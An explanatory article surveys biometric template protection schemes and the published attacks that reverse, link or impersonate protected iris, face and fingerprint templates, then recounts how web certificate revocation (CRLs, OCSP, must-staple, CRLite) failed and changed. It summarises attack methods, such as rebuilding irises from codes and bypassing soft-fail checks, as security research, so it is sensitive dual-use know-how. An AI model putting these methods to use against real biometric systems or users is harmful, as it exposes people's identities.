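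Dodis and colleagues also showed that publishing an offset of *n* bits for a secret of *k* bits can reduce the reading's unpredictability by up to *n* − *k* bits, which limits how secret the key can be. In the example, the maximum loss is four bits out of six. The bits of a real biometric are far from independent coin tosses, so a long iris code is much easier to predict than its length suggests. A system that has to correct many errors may have little unpredictability left from which to make a key.

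### Templates from neural networks

Face recognition systems now use neural networks that turn a photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, often 512 of them. PolyProtect, the method that Stragapede and colleagues tested, transforms such lists. It takes the numbers a few at a time, raises each to a power, multiplies it by a coefficient and adds up the results. For five numbers *v*₁ to *v*₅ the formula is

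*p* = *c*₁*v*₁^*e*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂^*e*₂ + … + *c*₅*v*₅^*e*₅.

In the usual version, the powers are the numbers 1 to 5 in a random order, and the coefficients are random whole numbers between −50 and 50. The system stores the values of *p*. Each person has their own powers and coefficients, which should stay secret. If a person's template leaks, they get new ones.

The groups of five can overlap. Without overlap, 512 numbers shrink to 103, so a thief who knows the parameters has 103 equations for 512 unknowns. If neighbouring groups share four numbers, the template has 508 values and retains more information about the face, which makes it more accurate but easier to reverse. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, showed that random parameters are sometimes a poor choice. They now have the system attack each new template and draw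 new parameters until the attack fails. With an overlap of four, the system could not find suitable parameters for everyone.

*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) proposes renewing a face template by replacing the network rather than transforming the template. It argues that a newly trained model can produce a replacement for a leaked template without loss of accuracy, and that linking the old and new templates is very difficult without detailed knowledge of the training. The model must then be kept secret, which is hard if many enrolment stations need a copy.

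### Measuring unlinkability

For a long time, designers mostly supported their claims of unlinkability with verbal arguments. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel surveyed protection methods for face templates in *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* (2021) and found that most had not been tested numerically for unlinkability. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues had already published a suitable test in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (2018).

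The tester protects the same people's templates with several different keys, as if each person had enrolled with several organisations. A linkage function then compares templates across these databases and gives each pair a score *s*. The tester records how often each score occurs for pairs from the same person and for pairs from different people. The ratio of the two frequencies is

*L*(*s*) = *P*(*s* | same person) / *P*(*s* | different people).

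If *L*(*s*) is 1 or less, the score gives no reason to link the templates, and its linkability *D*(*s*) is 0. Otherwise

*D*(*s*) = (*L*(*s*) − 1) / (*L*(*s*) + 1).

*D*(*s*) is the probability that the two templates come from the same person minus the probability that they don't, if both were equally likely beforehand. The linkability of the whole system is the average of *D*(*s*) over pairs from the same person. It runs from 0, for templates the function cannot link at all, to 1, for templates it can always link.

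Suppose a function scores each pair as either high or low, and 60% of same-person pairs and 20% of different-person pairs score high. A high score has *L* = 3 and *D* = 0.5. A low score has *L* = 0.5 and so *D* = 0. The system's linkability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Gomez-Barrero and colleagues applied the measure to four methods, using ten keys for each. Iris codes XORed with random strings scored 0, as did homomorphically encrypted signatures. Bloom-filter templates of faces scored 0.07. Finger-vein images with rearranged blocks scored 0.92, although they would have passed two older tests of unlinkability.

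The result depends on the linkage function. The score rose from 0.07 to 0.25 when Gomez-Barrero and colleagues used the secret key to partly reconstruct the face features behind the Bloom filters before trying to link them. They recommend trying several functions and reporting the highest score, so a score of 0 means only that none of the functions tried could link anything. The result also depends on what the thief is assumed to have, since a thief who steals the random strings along with the protected iris codes can undo the XOR.

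Averaging can hide how the risk is spread among holders. Two other functions gave the Bloom filters similar totals. The first, which compared the number of ones, gave 0.08, and most of its scores were slightly informative. The second gave 0.06 because a few scores identified a pair as the same person almost with certainty, while the rest revealed next to nothing. An issuer would want to know which case applied, since the second leaves a small group of its holders exposed. However, the measure is cautious because it assumes even odds. This corresponds to searching a database of two people, and a thief searching for Alice among millions needs much stronger evidence.

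Stragapede and colleagues applied the same measure to PolyProtect. Unprotected face templates scored 0.757 and protected ones about 0.08, or slightly less when the system chose each person's parameters to keep their templates apart. Unprotected fingerprint templates scored only 0.277 because the network used for them was so poor at telling fingers apart that it could hardly link anything, so the low score does not indicate privacy.

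### What protection costs in accuracy

Researchers often summarise accuracy by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the matching threshold where the false match rate and the false non-match rate are the same. Jin and colleagues measured it on public fingerprint collections of 100 fingers each. Without protection, the rate was 0.20% on an easy collection and 2.30% on a harder one. With protection, the rate depended on whether each person had a separate token or everyone had the same one. Testers give everyone the same token to simulate a thief who has stolen the victim's.

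| Method | Easy collection, separate tokens | Easy collection, same token | Harder collection, separate tokens | Harder collection, same token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index-of-Max with random directions | 0.16% | 0.22% | 2.51% | 3.07% |
| Index-of-Max with shuffling | 0.20% | 0.43% | 1.94% | 6.60% |
| BioHashing | not given | 15% | not given | 27% |

The BioHashing figures come from an earlier system that used different fingerprint features, so they are not a strict comparison, but they illustrate a common testing problem. If everyone has a separate token, two strangers' templates differ because their tokens differ, even if their fingerprint features are similar. A method that ignored the finger and checked only the token would get a perfect score in such a test. Results with separate tokens are therefore weak evidence of how well a method distinguishes people by their bodies.

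An issuer checking for repeat enrolments has to compare a newcomer with each stored template under the same parameters, so the relevant figures are those for a shared token. Jin and colleagues compared only 4,950 pairs of different fingers per collection, far too few to show how a method would perform at the false match rates that an issuer with millions of holders needs.

The same pattern appears with faces. In the Ethiopian test by Stragapede and colleagues, the unprotected system recognised 94.3% of returning people at a false match rate of one in 10,000. PolyProtect with personal parameters recognised between 93.4% and 96.4%, depending on the overlap, so most settings seemed to do better than no protection. When the impostor used the victim's stolen parameters, recognition fell to between 87.5% and 94.2%. The best of these results came from the largest overlap, at which an attacker could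 reverse 98% of the templates.

Accuracy can also collapse when embeddings contain large numbers. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues applied PolyProtect to two face networks that were about equally accurate without it. On one set of photographs, the first network's miss rate rose from 0.1% to 53.3% when the groups did not overlap, while the second network's rose only to 1.1%. The first network's embeddings contained numbers as large as 4, while the second's stayed below about 0.7. The fifth power of 4 is 1,024, and that of 0.7 is 0.17, so the transformation greatly exaggerated small differences between the first network's embeddings of two photographs of the same person. Scaling the embeddings to a common range beforehand brought that network's miss rate down to 0.3%.

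All these tests of PolyProtect gave each person separate parameters, which makes repeat enrolments harder to find. In *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (2026), the same three researchers asked whether everyone in a system could share one set of parameters, since parameters that protect one face well might leave another easy to reconstruct. They found that parameters chosen for one person also protected others, and that they could choose suitable parameters using random numbers in place of faces. The experiments tested whether templates could be reversed, but not how reliably a system with shared parameters would find duplicates.

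### Comparing encrypted templates

Homomorphic encryption, which one version of Janus uses, lets a server compare templates without decrypting them, with little loss of accuracy. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (2026) reports a distance of 0.1627 both with and without encryption for one pair of scans of the same eye. For two different people, the distances were 0.4701 and 0.4703.

Each of those encrypted comparisons took almost five minutes, compared with three thousandths of a second for an unencrypted one. At that speed, a single machine would need about 170 years to check one newcomer against 18 million people.

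Designs made for searching are much faster. *IDFace* (2025) converts face templates into a form that can be compared quickly and packs them tightly into the encrypted data. It searched a million encrypted templates in 126 milliseconds, about twice as long as an unencrypted search. If search time grows in proportion to the number of templates, searching 18 million would take a little over two seconds. *Secure and Scalable Face Retrieval via Cancelable Product Quantization* (2025) avoids homomorphic encryption and instead searches compressed templates scrambled with a random key. Its search was 566 times as fast as a conventional encrypted search at comparable accuracy.

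Searches are slower still if the issuer doesn't trust the server to calculate honestly. A dishonest server could let an accomplice enrol twice by reporting that they matched nobody. *BioZKFHE* (2026) adds proofs that the server did the comparison correctly. With these proofs, a search took 22 to 44 seconds for 10,000 to 40,000 templates, with almost no loss of accuracy. That might be acceptable for an aid programme, but it is far too slow for an issuer with millions of holders.

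Encryption helps with renewal only while the key is safe. If thieves copy the encrypted database without the key, the issuer can re-encrypt the templates under a new key and destroy the old key, and the stolen copy stays unreadable. If they also get the key, they can recover every template in full, as Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel point out.

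## Published attacks on protected templates

Replacing a leaked template helps only if a thief cannot use the old one to reconstruct an image of the person's eye or face, and cannot link it to the new one. A reconstructed image will match the replacement too, and a link lets the leaked template go on identifying the person. Researchers have shown that many protection methods fail to prevent reconstruction, linking or both, sometimes within a year or two of the method's publication.

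The results depend heavily on what the researchers assume about the attacker. Most assume that the attacker has the stored template and knows how the system works. Many also assume that the attacker has the person's token, because people lose tokens and choose weak passwords.

### Stolen tokens

BioHashing combines a biometric with a secret number on a token, and its designers reported equal error rates of zero for faces, fingerprints and palmprints. In *An Analysis of BioHashing and Its Variants*, Kong, Cheung and colleagues traced these results to the tests, in which no impostor had the victim's token. They repeated the experiment with 50 people from a public collection of face photographs, using four pictures of each person for enrolment and four from a session two weeks later for checking. They deliberately chose a simple method of extracting face features that could not recognise everyone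 correctly by itself. With a separate token for each person, the error rate still fell to zero once the stored code had about 100 bits.

When the impostors had the right token, BioHashing did worse than a plain comparison of the unprotected features. Its random directions are not chosen to tell people apart, so they discard some of the information that does. Kong and colleagues also point out that if nobody could lose, steal or share a token, the system could check the token instead of the face.

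In *Remarks on BioHashing based cancelable biometrics in verification system*, BioHashing's designers accept that the method's main drawback is "great degradation in performance" after a token theft, and they propose a different classifier to reduce it. An issuer can replace a stolen token, but until the owner reports the theft, the system is easier to fool than one without template protection.

### Eyes rebuilt from iris codes

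Galbally, Ross and colleagues (2013) showed in *Iris Image Reconstruction from Binary Templates* that an image of the iris can be reconstructed from an unprotected iris code. Many researchers had long believed that the code held too little information for this. The attacker has a stolen code and an iris-matching program that reports how similar an image is to it. The program can be freely available and can differ from the one the attacker hopes to fool.

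They made five images from each of 420 codes, one for each eye of 210 people, and tested the images on VeriEye, a commercial matcher whose inner workings they did not know. The table gives the share of attempts that VeriEye accepted.

| VeriEye's false match rate | One image, against the scan behind the stolen code | One image, against another scan of the eye | Any of five images, against another scan of the eye |
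|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 81.2% | 66.7% | 92.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 90.9% |
| 1 in a million | 69.0% | 49.1% | 82.8% |

The last two columns matter most for revocation, because an issuer that rescans Alice after a leak gets another scan of the same eye. A thief with five images to try would usually still match the new scan, even at a setting that Galbally and colleagues considered unrealistically strict.

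The rebuilt images did not look much like the originals. An iris code leaves out the strength of the filter's responses, so many different images produce nearly the same code, and an attacker can use any of them. The codes do have to be close, however. When Galbally and colleagues accepted rougher reconstructions, average success at the 1 in 10,000 setting fell from 83.6% to 7.9%. The more accurate reconstructions still took only a few minutes each.

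The published attacks were not tested on World's codes. But if a thief rebuilt those codes from stolen shares, new codes computed from the same eyes would probably not shut the thief out.

The thief cannot use Alice's iris to get a second credential from the issuer where she enrolled, because it will match her record and the issuer will refuse. But the thief could enrol in her place with an issuer she has not joined, or get a replacement for her credential from any issuer that accepts an iris scan as grounds for replacing a lost one.

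### Faces rebuilt from neural-network templates

For faces, attackers now train a second network to turn templates back into pictures. *LBFTI* (2026) makes the typical assumption that the attacker has the victim's template, perhaps from a database leak, an insider or an intercepted transmission. The attacker is also assumed to be able to run any number of other photographs through the recognition system and see the resulting templates, but doesn't need to know how the network works internally. A good reconstruction has to fool both the system that produced the template and a different recognition system that wasn't used in the attacker's training.

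Faces reconstructed by earlier attacks tended to have blurry eyes, noses and mouths, and did not work well against systems other than the target. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) improved on both by adding information about individual facial features from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and by producing the picture with StyleGAN, a face generator. It reports higher identification accuracy and better transfer to other systems than earlier attacks, across several recognition networks and collections of photographs. *GMoE-FTI* (2026) describes its method as universal. Success rates from older face studies, especially for fooling a second system, are therefore best read as minimums. This does not apply to the iris figures above, because an iris code is a different kind of template.

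Replacing the recognition network, one proposed way to renew face templates, may not stop a thief who can reconstruct a convincing face from the old template. The replacement makes the old and new templates hard to compare, but the thief can submit the reconstructed image to the new network instead, and it will match if the reconstruction transfers well between systems. Keeping the new network secret would not necessarily prevent this, because transfer attacks are designed to fool systems the attacker has never seen.

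### Learning a template from the system's answers

*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes an attack that requires only a system's decisions to accept or reject, not a stolen database. In under two seconds, it recovered face templates of 512 numbers almost exactly, with an error below 0.00007, for two well-known networks, ArcFace and FaceNet. A simpler approach with the same number of attempts left an error of at least 0.3, about a third of the distance the systems tolerated between two pictures of one person.

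*How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) adds an existing face generator and steers it, without further training, towards pictures that fit the matcher's feedback. This presumably helps because the generator produces only plausible faces, which rules out most of the templates that the feedback alone would allow.

Encrypting the templates or splitting them among several parties does little against this kind of attack, because the system still has to give correct answers. The issuer has to limit how many answers anyone can collect and how much each one reveals. World's system is less exposed than most because it can reveal only whether a newcomer matched anyone, which reveals less than an answer about a named person, and because every attempt requires a scan at an Orb. A service that allows unlimited attempts to log in by face from home would be much more exposed.

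### Two records of the same person

Renewal creates its own problem because a thief may obtain both the old and new records. A record that is safe alone may be unsafe if the thief also has another from the same person.

Fuzzy commitment stores the offset between a biometric reading and a random codeword. In *Privacy Weaknesses in Biometric Sketches*, Simoens, Tuyls and Preneel (2009) showed how to link such records and, in some settings, reverse them by exploiting the structure of the error-correcting code. Two offsets from the same eye contain nearly the same reading, so the difference between them lies close to another codeword, which is rarely true of offsets from different people. A thief can therefore tell that two records came from the same eye without learning either reading.

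Kelkboom and colleagues proposed a repair in 2011: shuffle the bits of each reading in a different order for every record and store the order openly. Tams (2014), in *Decodability Attack against the Fuzzy Commitment Scheme with Public Feature Transforms*, found that the shuffling stopped the original comparison attack but allowed another, which Simoens and colleagues had also analysed. In tests with 255-bit records whose readings differed by no more than five bits, this attack recognised every related pair and linked no unrelated ones. It also recovered both readings in full for about half of the related pairs, so the repair exposed biometric data that the original weakness left hidden.

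The attack slows down quickly as the readings differ more, from a fraction of a second for identical readings to 21 minutes for readings that differed in five bits. Five bits in 255 is 2%, whereas World's iris codes typically differ in about 20% of their bits between sessions, so two separate scans would normally be too different for the attack to work. The risk is greatest when an organisation makes several records from a single scan. Tams argues that no public shuffling of this kind can fix the problem for strings of bits protected with the usual linear codes, although a similar fix can work for readings made up of larger symbols.

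A related scheme, the fuzzy vault, hides the points of a fingerprint among many decoys. The decoys differ in each vault but the real points recur, so comparing two vaults made from the same finger can reveal the real points. Kholmatov and Yanıkoğlu (2008), in *Realization of correlation attack against fuzzy vault scheme*, tested this on 200 such pairs. Given both vaults in a pair, they unlocked the vaults 59% of the time. For 41% of all the vaults, they could also narrow the search for the matching vault to a short list.

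A single vault is not very safe either, because of the false match rate (Tams, 2013, *Attacks and Countermeasures in Fingerprint*). If one finger in 10,000 matches by accident, a thief with a large collection of fingerprints can expect to open a vault after about 10,000 tries, however long the secret inside it is. Tams concludes that one fingerprint is not enough for a secure scheme of this type. Using more fingers would make accidental matches less likely but would not stop a thief from correlating two vaults.

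Tams reports that Blanton and Aliasgari found that no scheme in this family is safe to reuse unless the organisation also encrypts the records with secret keys. An issuer that wants to renew such records therefore loses the advantage of having no other secret to keep.

PolyProtect, which turns face templates into sums of powers, also weakens with each leaked renewal, because an attacker who knows the new template's parameters gets more equations about the same face. Stragapede and colleagues found that the chance of reconstructing the face template rose with the number of protected templates they combined. They computed all the protected templates from a single unprotected one, which favours the attacker, since a new photograph would have given slightly different numbers. Stricter matching thresholds lowered the attacker's success because the reconstruction had to be closer to the original.

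If an issuer renews PolyProtect templates after every leak, a thief who keeps stealing them therefore learns more each time. This suggests a limit on how many times an issuer can safely renew the template for one face. The limit would depend on the overlap and on whether the thief gets the parameters each time.

### Later schemes

Bloom-filter templates, which record the columns of an iris code as ones in a long row, can be linked because the secret key flips the same bits in every column. Equal columns stay equal, so the number of ones is the same under every key. Two unrelated random rows would have the same number of ones at most 4% of the time. In *When a Bloom Filter is a Doom Filter*, Hermans, Mennink and Peeters added another check that needs no key and calculated that a thief could tell two templates of one scan from two random ones with at least 96% probability.

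Hermans and colleagues confirmed the designers' calculation that a row does not reveal the iris code behind it, but only for random data. Neighbouring columns of a real iris resemble each other, which may make the rows easier to reverse. They also showed that someone who had both a template and the iris data behind it could find the key with at most a few hundred guesses. The key therefore failed to prevent linking, which the designers had stated was its only purpose. Hermans and colleagues recommended computing the rows with a one-way function, a change that the designers had already suggested and that would slow the system down.

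The 96% figure applies to two templates made from the same scan. In later tests on faces by Gomez-Barrero and colleagues, counting the ones gave a linkability of only 0.08. Part of the difference may come from using separate photographs, which changes some of the columns and therefore the number of ones.

The clearest case of revocation itself failing is Index-of-Max hashing, which records the random direction in each group that gives the largest total. Jin and colleagues claimed that it would withstand attack even if the token leaked. In *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing*, Atighehchi, Ghammam and colleagues (2019) tested it on fingerprint data supplied by its designers, using an attacker who has one person's token and template. Impersonating that person took seconds for both versions of the scheme, although the designers had estimated 2⁴²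 operations for the version with random directions and 2²⁵² for the version with shuffling.

An attacker can do better than the guessing assumed in the designers' estimate. From each stored number, the attacker learns which total was the largest in its group, and a whole template contains thousands of these numbers. Any features consistent with them produce the same template, whether or not they resemble a real finger, so a thief can be accepted without recovering the exact features. Recovering those is still infeasible. Atighehchi and colleagues cut the estimated work from 2³⁶⁴¹ operations to 2³⁴³³, which makes no practical difference.

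They then simulated a revocation, in which the person gets a new token and enrols again. The thief learns the new token but never sees the new template. In the version with random directions, false features made from the old record agreed with the new template at 44.6% of positions on average over 100 people, and at 17.7% in the worst case for the thief. The system required only 6%, so they expect the thief to succeed every time. Unrelated templates would agree at about that level by chance, and a stricter threshold might block some of these attempts. But with four old records of the same person, the average agreement rose to 56%. They report that revocation also fails in the version with shuffling.

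This attack requires knowing the new token. The designers did not intend the scheme to depend on keeping tokens secret, and an issuer that searches for repeat enrolments needs access to them.

Atighehchi and colleagues could also tell whether two templates with different tokens came from one person. They were right 97% of the time for random directions and 83% for shuffling, compared with 50% for guessing. The designers' own test had compared only matching scores, whereas this attack partly reversed both templates and compared the results. Partial reconstruction had also made Bloom filters easier to link. An issuer should therefore give little weight to unlinkability claims based only on matching scores.

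### Checking for a live person

Nearly all of these experiments fed images or features directly into the software. A thief who wants to enrol as Alice at a staffed station or an Orb also has to get past a camera and a check that a living person is in front of it. This check does not depend on Alice's template being secret, so it is still useful after a leak. If it fails, the issuer can improve it by changing the camera or its software.

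Matching software is no substitute for an attendant who can see the applicant. VeriEye matched Galbally and colleagues' artificial iris images to real people, even though the images had a black disc for a pupil, a plain white background, and no eyelids or lashes. The researchers recommend confirming that a sample really is an eye before trying to recognise it. People can't reliably spot a fake from the picture either. When the researchers smoothed the rebuilt irises and placed them in photographs of real eyes, 25 non-experts who judged 50 real and 50 artificial images got 37.7% of them wrong. An attendant has a much easier task, since a printed eye is hard to hold up discreetly.

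*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) cites a 2023 investigation in which the consumer group Which? easily fooled the face recognition on some smartphones with a flat photograph. An issuer that enrols people through their own phones would need considerably stronger checks.

Remote enrolment is also vulnerable to injection attacks, in which a fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds a video into the software as if the camera had just recorded it. Checks for the edge of a screen or the grain of paper fail because neither is present, and asking the applicant to blink or turn their head helps less if a generator can produce the movement. The issuer needs evidence that the images came from a genuine camera, such as a signature that the camera adds. The success rates for rebuilt irises give some idea of what happens without such evidence, because the researchers were in effect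 injecting their images. Those rates do not show how often a rebuilt iris or face would pass a good live-presence check.

Live-presence checks also stop a fraud that template protection cannot. An attacker with a face generator can produce any number of faces that belong to no one, without needing anyone's template. Deduplication would find no match for these faces and admit each as a new person. The check therefore matters for limiting each person to one credential, even if no template has leaked. It does not protect Alice's privacy, because a thief can search other organisations' files for her face without appearing in front of a camera.

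## Why certificate revocation failed on the web

Once a thief holds a credential, the issuer has to revoke it and every service has to learn that it was revoked, because a better live-presence check doesn't help at that point. Websites have long had this problem with the certificates that secure their connections. For most of that time revocation worked badly, even though a website's certificate is public and nobody needs to hide whose it is.

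### What a web certificate vouches for

When Alice visits her bank's website, the bank's server sends her browser a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank's web address. The server then proves that it has the matching private key. A certificate authority signs the certificate, usually after checking only that the applicant controls the address, for instance by asking them to post a chosen file there. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, and nearly all of them can issue a certificate for any address.

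Anyone who steals the bank's private key can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires, so the bank asks the authority to revoke the certificate. Revocation doesn't alter the certificate itself. The only record that nobody should use it is its entry on the authority's list of revoked certificates, according to *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. A browser that doesn't check the list will still accept the certificate.

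### Lists, queries and staples

The oldest way to check is to download that list, called a certificate revocation list or CRL, and look for the certificate's serial number. The authority learns little about Alice's browsing, because one list covers many sites. But a browser has to fetch the list before it can safely show the page, and lists can be long. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found that the list for the median certificate was 51 kB and the longest was 76 MB. Authorities also pay for these downloads. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, cites an estimate that one wave of revocations in 2014 added $400,000 to a single authority's monthly bandwidth bill.

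The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser ask the certificate authority whether a certificate has been revoked and get a short signed answer. The authority then learns that somebody at Alice's internet address is visiting her bank. So does anyone watching the connection because, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, browsers usually send these queries unencrypted.

OCSP stapling avoids this. The bank's server regularly requests the signed answer and sends a copy to each visitor along with the certificate. The authority hears only from the bank, and nobody can forge the answer without the authority's key. But website owners have to turn stapling on, and few did. In a scan from March 2015, Liu and colleagues found it on only 2.6% of servers with valid certificates, though a single scan misses some servers that support it.

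### Why soft-fail defeats the check

If a browser gets no answer to a revocation check, it can refuse to connect (hard-fail) or accept the certificate anyway (soft-fail). Browser makers mostly chose soft-fail because, under hard-fail, a fault at one certificate authority would make thousands of working websites unreachable, and users would blame the browser.

To use the bank's stolen key against Alice, a thief must first get her browser to connect to the wrong server. A thief who does this by controlling a café's wifi can also block her browser's query to the authority, and under soft-fail the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. Stapling doesn't help, because the thief's server can leave out the staple. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* attributes the argument about blocked queries to Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome. Chrome did not make live checks by default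 for most certificates.

A soft-fail check still catches an attacker who can redirect traffic meant for the bank but can't interfere with traffic to the authority. It fails against attackers who control the victim's connection, who are best placed to use a stolen key.

Liu and colleagues tested how browsers handled revocation. They set up their own certificate authority, made the browsers trust it, and built 244 test sites with different combinations of revoked certificates and unavailable revocation information. They visited these sites with 30 combinations of browser and operating system. With default settings, no browser checked every certificate and rejected those whose status it could not get, though Internet Explorer came closest. Firefox ignored CRLs. No mobile browser checked whether certificates were revoked, and those on Android requested staples but accepted a certificate even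 when the staple marked it as revoked.

### The attempt to require an answer

The OCSP must-staple extension was meant to let sites opt out of soft-fail. It marks a certificate so that a browser will refuse it unless it comes with a valid staple. A thief can't use a revoked certificate by leaving out the staple, and the authority still learns nothing about visitors. The thief may be able to replay a staple from before the revocation, but only until that staple expires.

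In *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, Chung, Lok and colleagues examined 113 million valid certificates in April 2018 and found the Must-Staple extension on 29,709 of them, or about 0.02%. They also queried 536 of the servers that answer OCSP requests every hour from six locations for a little over four months. At least one outage, usually lasting a few hours, affected 36.8% of the servers. A two-hour failure at the certificate authority Comodo left clients in three of the six locations unable to get the status of about 163,000 popular sites. Some responses stayed valid far too long, in one case for 1,251 days, so a response stapled from before a site's key was stolen could have hidden the revocation for years.

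An outage of a few hours needn't break a must-staple site, because its server can keep using a stored answer until that answer expires. But the server has to fetch a new one before then, and Chung and colleagues found that neither Apache nor Nginx, two of the most popular web server programs, handled stapling correctly. Among the major browsers, only Firefox enforced must-staple, and not on iPhones. In a discussion thread called *Feature request*, a Chrome developer said must-staple was not on the browser's roadmap because of reliability problems seen in user data. Website owners who used must-staple therefore risked downtime for protection that most visitors' browsers would ignore.

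### Heartbleed and the owners who did not revoke

Even a perfect revocation check only finds certificates that somebody has revoked. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, possibly including the private key, without leaving a trace. Owners of affected sites couldn't tell whether anyone had stolen their keys, so they all had reason to install the fix, get a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate.

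Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used Heartbleed as a natural experiment in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. They collected the certificates of the million most popular sites from roughly weekly scans of the internet, and inferred from each server's software features whether it had ever been vulnerable to the bug. They found 107,712 certificates whose keys could have leaked. Three weeks after the bug was announced, owners had replaced only 26.7% of these certificates and revoked less than 13%.

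Owners who did react to Heartbleed failed to revoke 60% of the certificates they replaced because of it, so anyone who had stolen an old key could still use it. About a fifth of these unrevoked certificates had at least two years left before they expired. In 4.1% of the replacements, the new certificate used the same key as the old one, which made the replacement pointless. Zhang and colleagues blame people rather than technology for the delays. Revocations dropped every weekend, although 95% of the authorities' lists were less than a day old and could have included new entries.

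Liu and colleagues found that by March 2015, authorities had revoked over 8% of all unexpired certificates, compared with just over 1% before Heartbleed. Among certificates that websites were still using, the share was below 1%. This smaller figure measures how many owners forgot to install a replacement. It is a poor measure of the danger, because a thief can keep using a certificate long after its owner has stopped.

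### DigiNotar and DigiCert

In July 2011 an intruder in the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a false certificate for Google's websites. Attackers used it in August to intercept connections from people in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed this one and did not warn the public. The certificate became known at the end of August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities Google used.

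DigiNotar then revoked the Google certificate. It couldn't revoke all the other false certificates, because the intruder had tampered with its records and it didn't know what it had signed. Investigators eventually counted more than 500. Browser makers instead removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. This also invalidated the certificates of its honest customers, including parts of the Dutch government, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give them time to find replacements. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

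The security firm Fox-IT investigated the attack and used DigiNotar's OCSP records to estimate the number of victims. Requests to check whether the false Google certificate was still valid had come from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The attackers had no reason to block these requests, since DigiNotar was still confirming the certificate as valid. Fox-IT could make this estimate only because OCSP reveals to a certificate authority who is visiting which site.

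In July 2024, DigiCert, a large American certificate authority, discovered that for almost five years it had sometimes left out an underscore when checking that applicants controlled their web addresses. There was no sign that anyone had exploited the mistake, but industry rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke the 83,267 affected certificates, which belonged to 6,807 customers. Many customers replaced certificates by hand and asked for more time, some because their critical services would otherwise stop working. One customer, the payments company Alegeus, obtained a temporary restraining order. DigiCert gave customers in exceptional circumstances until 3 August, five days after its announcement.

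An authority faces this pressure even when it issues certificates automatically. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates through an automated system, announced that it would revoke about 3 million certificates because of a faulty check. It revoked 1.7 million and left the rest to avoid breaking sites that had not yet replaced theirs. An authority can be unable to enforce its own rules if too many people depend on certificates it ought to cancel.

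### Sending the list to the browser in advance

Browser makers can avoid live queries by collecting the revocations themselves and sending them out with other updates. The browser then checks its own copy, so neither the authority nor the browser maker learns which site Alice is visiting. An attacker in the café can't block this check, and could hide a revocation only by blocking her browser's updates from the time of the revocation until the attack.

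Google took this approach with Chrome's CRLSets, but kept them small by including only some revocations. Liu and colleagues found that CRLSets contained only 0.35% of all revoked certificates, and only 41 of the 392 revoked certificates among the thousand most popular websites. Google aims to cover the revocations that matter most for security, and many of the others are administrative. According to Schanck, by October 2024 CRLSets listed about as many certificates as authorities had marked as having a compromised key. But those marks are unreliable. Only about 1.2% of the revocations that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Heartbleed were marked this way, though a compromised key was presumably the reason for nearly all of them.

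*CRLite*, by Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, proposed in 2017 to send browsers every revocation in compressed form. Mozilla built the system but didn't turn it on for everyone because the downloads were too large. Schanck, who works at Mozilla, solved this with a more compact format called Clubcards.

Both versions rely on public logs, known as Certificate Transparency, in which authorities record the certificates they issue. Suppose that the logs contain a million certificates and that 10,000 of them are revoked. Mozilla first builds a filter that flags every revoked certificate but also flags one in 64 of the valid ones by accident, about 15,500 in all. Because Mozilla knows every certificate in the logs, it can work out which ones these are. It then adds a second table with one bit for each flagged certificate, to separate the revoked from the valid. If *r* of *n* certificates are revoked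 and the filter wrongly flags one valid certificate in 2^*k*, the two parts together need about

*rk* + *r* + (*n* − *r*)/2^*k* bits.

Here *k* is 6, and the total is about 85,500 bits, or 10.7 kB. At the 38 bytes per entry that Liu and colleagues measured in ordinary CRLs, the same revocations would take 380 kB. Clubcards save more space by treating each authority's certificates separately, because some authorities revoke far more often than others. An authority that has revoked nothing needs almost no space.

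On real data from October 2024, Schanck fitted the status of 903 million certificates, 8.7 million of them revoked, into 7 MB. In a test version of Firefox, the system handled 93% of revocation checks. Most of the rest concerned certificates that the downloaded data did not cover, probably because they were new or came from private authorities.

In 2025, Mozilla turned the system on for all desktop users in Firefox 137, with downloads averaging 300 kB a day. It described Firefox as the first and only browser with fast, comprehensive and private revocation checking. It also announced that Firefox 142 would stop making OCSP queries for ordinary certificates, so a certificate too new to be covered by the downloaded data may briefly go unchecked.

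Let's Encrypt had by then decided to abandon OCSP. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) gave privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who asked about which site, but a government could have compelled it to. The service was also expensive to run. It handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025), and closed on 6 August 2025. Must-staple ended with it, and Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as CRLs, which browser makers can collect and compress.

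### Letting certificates expire sooner

Expiry has an advantage over all these methods. The browser needs only the date in the certificate and a correct clock, so the certificate expires even if an attacker cuts off every other connection. The industry is therefore shortening certificate lifetimes. This also keeps revocation lists short, because authorities can remove certificates that have expired.

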